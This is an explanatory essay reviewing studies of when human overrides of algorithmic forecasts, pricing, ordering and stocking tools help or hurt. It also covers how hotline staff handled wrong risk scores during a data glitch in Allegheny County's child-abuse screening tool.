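The 2024 experiment by Fahimnia and colleagues had 368 participants, about 85% of them experienced forecasters. Each participant made four forecasts of the next week's sales after seeing 30 weeks of sales, two for ordinary weeks and two for weeks with a promotion. Forecasts for a long-life product were almost unbiased when participants heard nothing about service levels, at 0.3% too low in ordinary weeks and 1.2% too low in promotion weeks. When participants heard that the retailer wanted enough stock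 98.5% of the time, their forecasts were 3.4% and 7.2% too high. The 98.5% target also raised forecasts for bread with a shelf life of one day, even though unsold bread goes to waste.

A target of 85% did not have this effect, and forecasts for the long-life product were 3% to 4% too low. If participants had only been adding a safety margin, they should still have forecast high, because 85% is well above 50%. Fahimnia and colleagues suggest that people took the lower target as a sign of a weak retailer whose promotions would fail. If so, some participants treated the target as information about demand, which it was not. Participants also had no model's forecast to adjust, so the size of the effect may be different at work.

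### Promotions

A promotion looks like an ideal case for human adjustment because the planner knows it is coming, the model does not, and it can have a large effect on sales. In *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012) tested this with 18,096 weekly forecasts from a maker of household products. About 8% of the forecasts were for weeks with a promotion, and planners adjusted nearly all of those.

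The planners made the promotion forecasts worse. The mean percentage error rose from 59% to 97%, and the median rose slightly, from 47% to 50%. Again, they adjusted in the right direction, but too far. During promotions, the model's forecast was typically about 30% below actual sales, and the adjusted forecast was typically 16% above them.

The harm came from the largest adjustments. Trapero and colleagues measured each adjustment against the standard deviation of the product's sales. Upward adjustments of up to about three standard deviations reduced error on average, and most adjustments were in this range. Larger upward adjustments increased error, and a few were nearly ten standard deviations. This is largely consistent with the finding that larger adjustments do better. At the four British companies, the researchers compared broad groups, such as the largest and smallest quarters of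 adjustments, and there too the overestimates grew with the size of the adjustment. Moderately large adjustments usually seem to reflect a real event, while the very largest seem to also reflect a wild guess about its effect.

Trapero and colleagues then built a model whose only information about promotions was whether each week had one, and which estimated their effect from past promotions. The average error in promotion weeks, in units of each product's standard deviation, was 0.96 for the original model, 1.12 for the planners and 0.89 for the new model. Much of the planners' private information was therefore private only because nobody had put the promotion calendar into the forecasting system.

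But the planners' forecasts still helped to predict sales after Trapero and colleagues took the new model's forecasts into account, so the planners had information that the model lacked. A weighted blend of the two, with different weights for very large adjustments, gave the lowest error of all on promotions that the researchers had held back for testing. Planners presumably knew that some promotions would be bigger than others, which a yes-or-no variable cannot capture. A model with the size of the discount and the type of advertising might include some of this knowledge. The blend also relies on planners adjusting as before, and they might not if they knew a computer would reweight their numbers.

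Extra information can lead people to badly misjudge the size of a promotion's effect, even when they have past promotions to learn from. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal ran two experiments with realistic forecasting software. Participants saw a statistical forecast and the average increase in sales from past promotions, along with other information that had either no predictive value or an unknown one. The best strategy was to stay close to the average increase, but the other information drew participants away from it.

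Some of this information may be less useful than it looks. Suppose promotions for a type of product raise sales by 50% on average, and a planner forecasts an 80% increase for the next one because a celebrity will front it. Nobody has measured the effect of a celebrity, and the 50% may already include part of it if some earlier promotions had celebrities too. A planner might also give too much weight to the most recent promotion, whose result is a single observation that may have been high or low by chance.

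In an earlier version of this research, *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015) found that participants were influenced by the size and timing of the last promotion. Participants also consistently underestimated the effects of promotions, whereas planners at the household products company overestimated them. So people do not seem to have a general tendency to overestimate promotions. When they work from a statistical forecast on a screen, they may stay too close to it. The overestimates at companies may owe more to things an experiment leaves out, such as pressure from marketing and fear of empty shelves.

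### Do planners use information that the model lacks?

The broadest test so far is less favourable to planners than the early results. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) collected about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, particularly large ones, typically improved them.

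The results varied widely between companies. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the analysis, report improvements in accuracy ranging from 16.5% to 84.4%. These figures appear to be the shares of products whose forecasts improved. The overall finding that planners help about half the time may therefore not hold at a particular company.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond more to irrelevant or uninformative cues. In a talk on the same research, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts. Are they beneficial?*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment. This is usually a poor reason to adjust, because a smoothing method has already responded to the error. After the bakery sold 160 loaves,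 its model raised the forecast from 120 to 128. If the manager raises it again because last week's forecast was too low, she uses the same sales figure twice.

These findings count strongly against the idea that planners improve forecasts mainly through private information. They also suggest that when planners did improve forecasts, it may have been because many of the models were poor. At the British retailer, repeating last week's sales was more accurate than either the system's forecasts or the planners'. Anyone who looked at the latest figure could have improved on such a system without knowing about any special event. At the four companies, adjustments in the direction that sales had just moved cut the median error by 6 points after a rise and 12 points after a fall. Adjustments against the latest movement made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suspect that the event behind the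 adjustment was often already affecting sales. If so, a more responsive model could have picked up part of the effect without the planner's adjustment.

The success of downward adjustments is open to the same doubt. A planner may lower a forecast because a customer has cancelled its orders, which is private information. But Trapero and colleagues suggest that planners at the household products company were often bringing forecasts back down after a promotion had ended. If so, the planners were correcting for a known weakness of exponential smoothing, and a model with the promotion calendar could do this for every product.

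Planners may still have private information, even though the evidence for it is weak. Company records contain the adjustments but rarely the reasons for them, and none of the four British companies recorded reasons effectively. Researchers therefore have to infer what planners knew from how accurate their forecasts were. A planner who knows about a real event but predicts twice its actual effect will seem to know nothing. Counting products can also hide rare successes. If a planner makes two excellent adjustments to a product's forecast in a year and forty pointless ones, the product may well count as a failure.

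Planners probably do sometimes have useful private information, but it probably explains only a small part of their adjusting. The rest seems to have other causes, such as recent errors, pressure to keep enough stock and the feeling that a forecast looks wrong. Planners who adjust all the time can lose the benefit of what they know, like the forecaster who adjusted in quiet weeks as well as event weeks.

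### Adjusting machine-learning forecasts

Modern forecasting systems can take account of weather, prices and discounts, so planners have fewer obvious omissions to correct. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied 30 million machine-learning forecasts at a large European grocery retailer, each for one product in one shop on one day in 2019. Planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Large increases were common and often inaccurate, while large reductions were rarer and generally more accurate, as in the older studies.

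*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, from Hoberg's university, KLU in Hamburg, reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved only half of those they changed. They tended to add too much for weather and discounts that the system had already included. A planner who expects a sunny weekend and raises the forecast for barbecue meat may be right that sales will rise, but there is nothing to add if the system has the same weather forecast.

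Hoberg adds that planners sometimes know about local events or competitors' actions that are missing from the system's data, and that they then have a more than 70% chance of improving the forecast. This is the most encouraging figure for private information in the field studies of planners, and the planners were adjusting forecasts from a system much better than exponential smoothing. But the study used data on products, weather and holidays, and apparently not planners' own reasons, so the link with local knowledge may be an interpretation of where adjustments worked. The success rate also does not measure how much the forecasts improved or got worse.

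McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving from a traditional model to an AI one. People made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, and they tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. But they reacted more strongly to errors when the system was an AI, even if it performed exactly as well as a traditional model. A change in the label gives a planner no new information about next week's sales. McKinley and colleagues think people react more strongly because they expect more from AI and so are more disappointed when it fails.

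A better system may also change which forecasts are worth a planner's time. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which people improved machine-learning forecasts most when the forecasts looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to help when horizons were short and uncertainty was high. Managers most want human judgment in uncertain situations, but if the uncertainty is mostly noise, a planner cannot foresee it any better than the model can. For sales several months away, the latest figures are also a weaker guide, and a planner's knowledge of the company's intentions may matter more. Planners do not necessarily concentrate on such forecasts. In a 2019 study that Fahimnia and colleagues describe, planners' adjustments became larger and more positive as the date of sale approached,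 without consistently making the forecasts more accurate.

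## Merchants and store managers, and costs the model leaves out

Researchers can judge a demand planner's forecast by comparing it with actual sales. Other overrides change a decision, such as how much to order, which products to stock or what to charge, and nothing that happens later shows what the right decision was. Researchers have to choose a measure for these overrides, usually cost, revenue or profit, and whether an override counts as an improvement can depend on that choice.

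In the bakery, the manager could accept the forecast of 120 loaves and still bake 140. Suppose sales vary around 120 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Forecasting 140 would double the mean squared error, from 400 to 800. But 140 loaves are enough on about 84% of Saturdays, and baking that many is most profitable if a missed sale costs the bakery a little over five times as much as a leftover loaf. If the two cost the same, she should bake 120, because the extra 20 loaves lose money on average.

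So an override that serves a goal the model omits can be profitable even if it looks like an error. But it can lose money, however sensible it looks, if the goal is worth less than what the person gives up for it.

### Supermarket orders

In *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, a 2007 working paper that became a journal article in 2010, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues studied five stores of a supermarket chain. An automated system recommended orders, and store managers could change them. Across 19,417 combinations of item and store, managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. If the system planned a large delivery for Friday, for example, a manager might take part of it on Wednesday.

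The system was meant to minimise costs, but it left out the cost of handling goods in the store, such as the staff time needed to unpack them and fill the shelves. It also left out the extra sales a store might make by having more of its products in stock. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers added value by taking both into account.

An override like this pays if it saves more of the omitted cost than it adds to the costs the system counts. Suppose that moving x crates from Friday to Wednesday saves €2 of overtime per crate. It also adds 0.1x² euros in storage costs, because the first crates fit on the shelves and later ones crowd the back room. The net gain is

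2x − 0.1x².

The store gains most by moving 10 crates, which saves €20 in overtime and adds €10 in storage costs. The store is €10 better off, but a report that counts only storage shows a €10 loss. Moving 20 crates gains nothing, and moving more than 20 loses money. As with forecasts, the override helps until it reaches twice the ideal size.

Small changes are more likely to help here than in forecasting. If the system has already found the plan with the lowest storage costs, moving a crate or two barely raises those costs, but moving even one saves overtime. A small forecast adjustment is usually a guess, whereas a manager who moves 3 crates away from a day when the staff are overworked knows that this will save overtime.

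The evidence from the supermarkets is indirect, because van Donselaar and colleagues inferred the managers' reasons from the orders they moved. The changes depended on things like case size relative to the item's average sales, free shelf space and how uncertain demand was. That fits an effort to spread out the work. The managers may partly have been making their own week easier, although a steadier workload is good for the store too.

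Van Donselaar and colleagues built an automatic method that did better than the managers, but it learned from the changes the managers had made to orders that were supposed to minimise costs. The method spread the workload more evenly than the managers had, with about the same average days of inventory. The original system had not taken the spread of workload into account at all, so the new method's better results don't show that the managers' changes did harm. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) lists the study among those in which people may have departed from an algorithm because it missed relevant costs or incentives.

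### Which car parts to keep

The best-known experiment on this kind of discretion took place at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and merchants, the staff who decide what the stores stock, could override it and keep a part. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) compared what happened with and without that power. Separately for each part, the company randomly chose the stores where merchants could override the tool, so the researchers could compare the same part under both arrangements. The main analysis used parts that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores. Simply comparing overridden and accepted recommendations would have been misleading, since merchants presumably override in cases that already differed from the others.

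The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for parts whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining parts.

One likely reason is that a tool has little sales data when a product is new. Suppose monthly sales of a part vary around a steady level with a standard deviation of 6 units. If the tool estimates that level by averaging n months of sales, its typical error is 6/√n units. A merchant whose own estimate is typically off by 2 units is therefore more accurate until the tool has nine months of data. After that, the merchant needs additional information to remain more accurate.

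Past sales of a growing product also understate its future sales. A part for a car launched two years ago may sell slowly because few of those cars have needed repairs yet. A merchant knows that the cars will age and garages will start asking for the part. For a mature product, the tool has years of data, and the sales figures already reflect most of what the merchant has learned from experience.

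The overall result may reflect a reluctance to drop products rather than knowledge of particular parts. Overriding a removal means keeping the part, so a merchant who simply disliked dropping products would also do well with growing parts and badly with declining ones. If reluctance explains much of the result, the company could get most of the benefit by setting the tool to keep young products.

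### Selling everything at Zara

The merchants may have kept too much stock, whereas managers at the fashion chain Zara were too keen to get rid of it. Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country decides how far to cut prices each week. Managers traditionally cut a price if the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and they usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock. In 2008 Zara tested a system that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. It raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a pilot in two countries.

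Selling everything can conflict with maximising revenue. If 100 coats would sell out at €30 but only 70 would sell at €50, the lower price brings in €3,000 and the higher one €3,500. The 30 unsold coats look like a failure, but the €500 lost by selling out at the lower price doesn't appear anywhere.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined the winter 2010 sale, when Zara operated in 56 countries. Managers followed 61% of the system's price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46% in countries where franchise companies did. When they overrode a recommendation, they more often set a lower price than a higher one. The system often recommended leaving a price unchanged and the manager cut it. The longer the stock seemed likely to last, the more often managers overrode the system and the further they moved the price. In countries with Zara-owned stores, each extra week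 the stock was expected to last made an override about 0.9 percentage points more likely.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides at Zara largely to managers' attachment to the old rule. A manager could have a good reason to clear stock, such as making room for the next season, but Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue. Zara first added a revenue measure to the managers' screens, which had no clear effect. A year later it added the previous year's figure for comparison, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. This supports the attachment explanation, because a reminder of last year's revenue should not have changed the managers' minds if they had been avoiding a real cost that the system ignored.

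The study gives better evidence of why managers overrode the system than of how much money they lost by doing so. Revenue improved as managers followed more of the recommendations, but Zara changed the screens in every country at once, so other changes could have contributed.

### Blocking discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, ran experiments that measured the effect of overrides on profit more directly. Its algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country, aiming to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can lower the price further but can't raise it. They may know about a trend too recent to show up in the data, and many products have only a short sales history. But the managers have too many products to set prices country by country, so they always propose the same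 discount for every country. A discount needed to clear boots in one country may needlessly reduce profit in another.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which Zalando randomly blocked managers' discounts on some products and allowed them on others. The researchers first ranked the discounts using Zalando's predictions of the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, all with discounts from the worse half of this ranking. The second lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries, regardless of the predicted quality of any discount. The table shows how blocking affected products for which managers had proposed discounts.

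| Discounts blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment, worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (not statistically significant) |
| Second experiment, better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The discounts in the better half therefore earned money that a ban on overrides would have lost. The first experiment gives good evidence that many discounts in the worse half did harm, but the 237% exaggerates the amount of money involved, because profits on these products were small to begin with and one part of the sample had been making a loss. Blocking a discount also leaves more clothes unsold, and Zalando may have had to sell them later at a larger discount, which a two-week experiment would miss.

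The company's own predictions could pick out the good discounts, which is surprising because the system should have had trouble doing so if those discounts had worked only because managers had information it lacked. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the limits on the algorithm explain this. Zalando restricts how much the algorithm can change a price in a week and how large a discount it can set, to limit the damage from an uncertain forecast. Managers could go beyond these limits. If this explanation is right, a manager's main contribution was often to recognise when a limit was too strict, which the company's forecast could then confirm. Managers may also have contributed fashion knowledge, but the experiments can't separate the two.

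### Local prices at a pharmacy chain

Zalando's managers set one price for many markets where the algorithm would have set several. At a Chinese pharmacy chain, by contrast, headquarters set uniform prices, and the store managers knew their neighbourhoods. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) describes a four-month period in which the chain let managers in ten stores set their own prices, within limits, for 48 non-prescription drugs.

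Managers changed little for two months. They then raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by an average of 5.7%, and sales of those drugs fell by 7.5%. The increases were larger in stores with few competitors nearby, so managers seem to have used their local knowledge to judge correctly where customers had fewer alternatives. But they overestimated how much more those customers would pay, much as demand planners overestimate the effect of promotions. Less experienced managers lost sales and revenue, while more experienced ones did not raise prices significantly.

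It is not clear that the higher prices hurt the company. A 5.7% rise in price and a 7.5% fall in sales would together reduce revenue by about 2%. For a drug with a 40% profit margin, they would increase profit by nearly 6%, because the pharmacy buys fewer packs and earns more on each. However, the study separately estimates that revenue from these drugs fell by 28.7%, which would reduce profit too. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the finding that revenue fell is more reliable than the estimates of how much. Either way, the managers earned commission on revenue, so they had little reason to sacrifice it for profit.

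In follow-up laboratory experiments, participants also tended to set prices too high. They raised prices more when they had to click to see information about demand than when it was already on the screen. This suggests that people focus on the price, which they can see and control, and think too little about the customers it will put off.

### Unusual orders at a metals retailer

Salespeople at an American metals retailer know much more about each customer than a pharmacy manager does. They sell aluminium and steel to other businesses without a price list, and often set a price after a phone call. A customer who needs metal urgently may be willing to pay more, but the computer has no record of the urgency. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer fitted an equation to each salesperson's past prices, as Goldberg had done with clinicians' ratings.

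In an eight-day experiment with 2,075 price quotes, salespeople first entered their own price. For a random 60% of quotes, they then saw the price from their own equation and could revise theirs. Profit averaged $105 per item on these quotes, about 11% more than the $94 on the rest. The gain came from customers accepting more of the quotes, even though salespeople moved their price towards the equation's only 19% of the time. (They made changes in that direction 14% of the time without seeing it.)

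Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then used a model of customer demand to simulate other ways of pricing 11,621 later quotes. Using the equations for every quote raised expected profit by 4.9% over the salespeople's own prices. The increase was 7.8% when a second model chose 32% of the quotes for the salespeople to price and left the rest to the equations. Salespeople tended to do better than their equations when an order was very small or very large, when the metal was unusually cheap or expensive, and when the customer wanted many different items. Columbia Business School's summary of the research, *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), adds orders from new customers, who have little history, as with a new car part.

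These quotes may include broken-leg cases, but the simulation does not prove it. An equation fitted mostly to ordinary orders can be badly wrong about a very large one, and a salesperson could beat it without learning anything special on the phone. The result of a cruder rule is slightly better evidence that salespeople had private information. That rule kept the salesperson's price only when it was far from the equation's, and it raised expected profit by 6.7%. As with large forecast adjustments, a big departure from someone's usual practice suggests they had a reason for it.

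Salespeople sometimes departed from their equations because of their own pay, which rose once they reached a monthly profit target. Late in the month, those who had not reached it charged less than the price their equations gave, apparently to close more deals, and those who had passed it charged more. Average profit per quote was $170 before they reached the target and $206 after. The company was better off leaving the target out of the equations, as Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer found that including it lowered expected profit in the simulation.

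### What separates the gains from the losses

These studies measure different outcomes, from workload to revenue to profit, so their figures can't be ranked. But private knowledge alone does not distinguish the good overrides from the bad ones, since the pharmacy managers knew their local competitors and still lost revenue.

Whether an override helps seems to depend more on what people can easily see. Supermarket managers could see deliveries piling up on busy days, a cost the system had left out. Zara's managers could see unsold clothes and the pharmacy managers could see their prices, but they could not see the revenue they would have earned at a different price, which a pricing model is built to estimate. So people are likely to improve a decision when they can see something the model leaves out, and to make it worse when what they see distracts them from something the model has already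 estimated well.

The amount of relevant data also matters. Overrides helped in cases such as growing products and unusual orders, where a model has few similar examples to learn from. They mostly lost money on mature car parts and routine metal orders, where the model had many similar examples.

A manager who overrides the algorithm because it omits a cost should be able to name that cost and estimate its size. The company can then decide whether it shares the manager's goal. It would presumably pay to avoid overtime on Fridays, but not to help a salesperson reach a bonus target by cutting prices. If the company shares the goal and the cost arises regularly, it can add the cost to the system, as van Donselaar and colleagues did by learning from the store managers.

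## Child-abuse hotline workers and a risk tool fed wrong data

People can also improve on a model when it is working from wrong data. Researchers rarely get to study this, because organisations seldom publicise faults in their systems. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is an exception. It uses a statistical tool to help decide which calls to its child-abuse hotline to investigate. For more than a year, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, and it often showed hotline workers the wrong score. The county was open about the fault and let researchers study what the workers did.

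### How the hotline uses the tool

When a teacher, doctor or neighbour calls, a hotline worker takes down the allegation and looks up the family in the county's records. State law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse. Most other reports concern neglect, and the hotline can either screen these in, which means sending an investigator to the home, or screen them out. Screening out a serious report can leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family.

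The records hold hundreds of items, including earlier reports, criminal history and mental health treatment. A worker spends only about half an hour on a call and its paperwork. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. The original version combined two models fitted to reports from 2010 to 2014. One predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years if the hotline screened the report in. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the hotline screened the report out.

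Workers saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If one child scored 15 for foster care and 1 for a repeat report, and a sibling scored 3 and 10, workers saw 15. If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in". The hotline could still screen out these reports, but only with a supervisor's approval.

According to Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, the worker gathered the information, judged the risk and recommended a decision before running the tool. A supervisor then read the report along with the score and made the final decision. So workers had usually formed an opinion before they saw the score, but supervisors had not.

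### The glitch

The tool took its inputs from live databases, and some of its queries wrongly returned zeros. It could therefore score a family with four earlier reports as if it had none. The county later recalculated the scores with corrected inputs, so each report from this period has two scores: the shown score, which staff saw, and the assessed score, which the tool should have shown. A few differences between the two have causes other than error, such as a change in who the county thought had harmed the child.

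The errors were common but mostly small. In a sample of 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, the score shown was too low in 53% of cases and too high in 24%. Among reports that should have had a flag, only about 10% had scores off by more than 5 points. Even so, the errors removed the flag from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one. They added a flag to only 41 reports that should not have had one.

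Most of the errors made scores too low, which makes sense because a zero usually erases something that would have raised the score. A zero could also raise a score by erasing something that would have lowered it. For example, the county has said that receiving public benefits went with a lower score for 45% of families.

Published accounts give different end dates for the glitch. Cheng and colleagues say December 2017, while Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, say February 2019. (The two Chengs are different people.) Hotline workers did not know about the glitch while it lasted.

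### What staff did with the wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) first checked whether staff were using the tool and found that they were. The hotline screened in about 45% of reports both before and after August 2016, but the mix of reports it screened in changed. Among reports with an assessed score high enough for a flag, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%. Still, staff screened in only 66% of the reports the tool flagged, even though rejecting a flag required a supervisor's approval.

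The most striking result concerns reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, which looked about equally risky to anyone who saw only the screen.

| Reports with a shown score of 11–15 | Screened in | Accepted for services after screening in |
|---|---|---|
| Shown score too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Shown score right or too high | about 30% | 15% |

"Accepted for services" means that, after an investigation, the county opened a case to help or monitor the family. Investigators work in separate offices and do not see the score (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*), so their findings are a fairly independent check on the hotline's decision. If staff had merely been less selective about reports whose scores were too low, a smaller share of those investigations should have led to a case.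 The share was more than three times as large, so these families probably did need more attention than their scores suggested.

Large errors did not seem to mislead staff either. When the foster-care score on display was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to screen in a report that should have been flagged as they were when the flag appeared.

The evidence on wrong flags is weaker. Staff screened in 57% of the reports flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, which suggests that they recognised some of the mistakes. But very few reports were flagged by mistake. If the number was close to the 41 in the later sample, the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

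### The 2022 reanalysis

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the data in a 2022 paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They used a different sample, in which the hotline screened in 57% of reports after the tool was introduced, so the rates in the two papers are not directly comparable. They also used a regression that controlled for the month, the worker who took the call and the type of allegation.

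The regression compares reports with the same assessed score, whereas the table above compares reports with similar shown scores. If staff had blindly followed the shown score, they would have screened in reports less often when that score was too low than when it was correct. If they had fully corrected the errors, the rates would have been equal. Instead, the odds of screening in were about 70% higher when the shown score was too low, which would raise an even chance to 63%.

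The families themselves must have differed, because even a perfect correction of the score would only have made the groups equal. Among screened-in families, the odds that the county would accept the family for services or reopen an old case were nearly three times as high when the shown score had been too low. Fogliato and colleagues found that the errors were not random and could be partly predicted from other facts about the case. This is unsurprising, since a false zero only matters for a family that has something on file. Families with a lot on file may also be at more risk than even the correct score indicates. Some of what looks like skilful correction in the 2020 figures therefore comes from differences between families.

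The reanalysis still gives strong evidence that low scores did not keep staff from investigating serious reports. Among reports that should have been flagged, staff screened in about the same share whether or not the flag appeared.

Wrong flags may have had more influence. The odds of screening in a report with a wrong flag were about 2.4 times those for a comparable report without one, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to a case. Both results are consistent with automation bias, but the estimates rest on 41 reports and did not meet the strict significance standard Fogliato and colleagues had set. They are also compatible with the earlier figure of 57%, which lies between the 45% for all reports and the 66% for flagged ones, so staff may have partly resisted the wrong flags and partly followed them.

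### Did staff notice that the scores were wrong?

De-Arteaga and colleagues presented their results as evidence that people can tell when a model is wrong, but staff could have produced the same pattern without suspecting a fault in the tool.

Suppose a worker always estimates risk on the tool's scale from the call and the records, then averages that estimate with the tool's score. The tool shows a 12 for two reports. In the first, the worker's estimate is also 12, so the average is 12. In the second, the tool has missed part of the family's history and the worker's estimate is 18, so the average is 15. The worker is more likely to screen in the second report and will appear to have caught the error, but gave the tool's score the same weight in both cases. A worker who could detect errors would give the score less weight when it was wrong.

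Much of the evidence fits this simpler explanation. Workers had information from the call, which the tool did not use, and could look up the correct records themselves. They usually reached a recommendation before running the tool. The screen did not show the tool's inputs, so nobody could see that a count of earlier reports had become zero.

In Cheng and Chouldechova's regressions, staff screened in reports whose displayed scores were too low about 27 percentage points more often than correctly scored reports with the same displayed score. Controlling for the month and the supervisor reduced the gap to 16 points, and controlling for the details of the report, such as the allegations and the children's ages, reduced it to 12. The recorded details of the call therefore explain little of the gap. More likely sources are the family's history and things that nobody wrote down, such as how the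 caller sounded.

Staff decisions also tracked the score more closely after the county fixed the glitch. During the glitch, each extra point on the shown score went with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of screening in, after allowing for the details of the report. In 2019, after the repair, the rise was about 1.9 percentage points. If staff had been responding only to the number on the screen, correcting the inputs should not have made much difference. The change suggests that staff were using the same facts that the tool now received correctly. However, the county also introduced new versions of the tool around that time, and staff may have come to trust it more, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repair.

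The best evidence that staff detected faults is their response to the largest errors. If they had always averaged the score with their own judgment, a score that was 12 points too low would have made them at least slightly less likely to screen in a report. Yet they screened in these reports as often as flagged ones. Perhaps they ignored a very low score for a family with an alarming file because it was so implausible. However, there were few errors of this size, and these families may have been unusually easy to recognise as high risk.

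Staff seem mostly to have used independent information, and may have noticed a fault when a score was absurd. Which of these happened made little difference to the children, but it matters a good deal to anyone designing such a system, because this protection depends on staff having another way to get the facts and the time to use it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing the tool's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the original records, leaving them to rely on the same wrong data.

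Staff corrected scores that were too high much less than scores that were too low. In Cheng and Chouldechova's analysis, a score that was too low raised the chance of screening in by 12 points compared with a correct score, while a score that was too high lowered it by only about 4 points. Someone who has the history open can easily spot that it is missing from the tool's data, but may find it harder to see why a score is too high. Staff may also have been cautious, since screening out a child in danger is usually the worse mistake. People don't always lean towards the more severe option, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

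### New and experienced workers

When the glitch began, many of the hotline's workers had years of practice at judging reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started later would cope as well with wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 workers into 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, 16 juniors, who had started after it arrived, and 49 temporary workers.

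The juniors' decisions followed the score somewhat more closely. The chance of screening in a report was about 15 percentage points higher at a score of 20 than at a score of 1 for seniors, and 21 points higher for juniors, when the reports were otherwise similar. Seniors also screened in more reports overall, by about 6 percentage points at a typical score of 13. Some of this may be due to the cases, because supervisors said they sometimes gave the more complex ones to experienced workers.

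But experience made no clear difference to how workers handled the glitch. For reports without a flag, a score that was too low was associated with a rise in the screen-in rate of 14 points for seniors, 15 for juniors and 14 for temporary workers. So people who had never done the job without the tool coped just as well. This fits the idea that workers were mainly reading the files, which takes less experience than sensing that a score is wrong. But the juniors may have had help, since Cheng and colleagues saw workers discuss reports across their cubicles, and every report went to a supervisor. A hotline staffed entirely by people who had learned the job with the tool might do less well.

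### Racial disparities with and without human judgment

About half of the neglect reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only about 13% of the population is Black. Critics worried that a tool based on government records would widen this disparity, because poorer families appear more often in those records. Researchers have compared the decisions hotline staff made using the tool with those the tool would have produced alone and with those staff made before they had it.

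Cheng and colleagues made the first comparison, using decisions up to May 2018. They imagined a policy of screening in every child with an assessed score of 15 or more and no one else.

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

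The cutoff of 15 makes the tool look worse than most other cutoffs would, but staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cutoff from 10 upwards. The county never intended to let the tool decide alone, so the comparison is mainly a warning against automating the decision. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar pattern using the scores staff actually saw.

Decisions can narrow the gap without being better, and on one measure these were worse. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to screen in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. The tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff using the tool were right for 46.5%.

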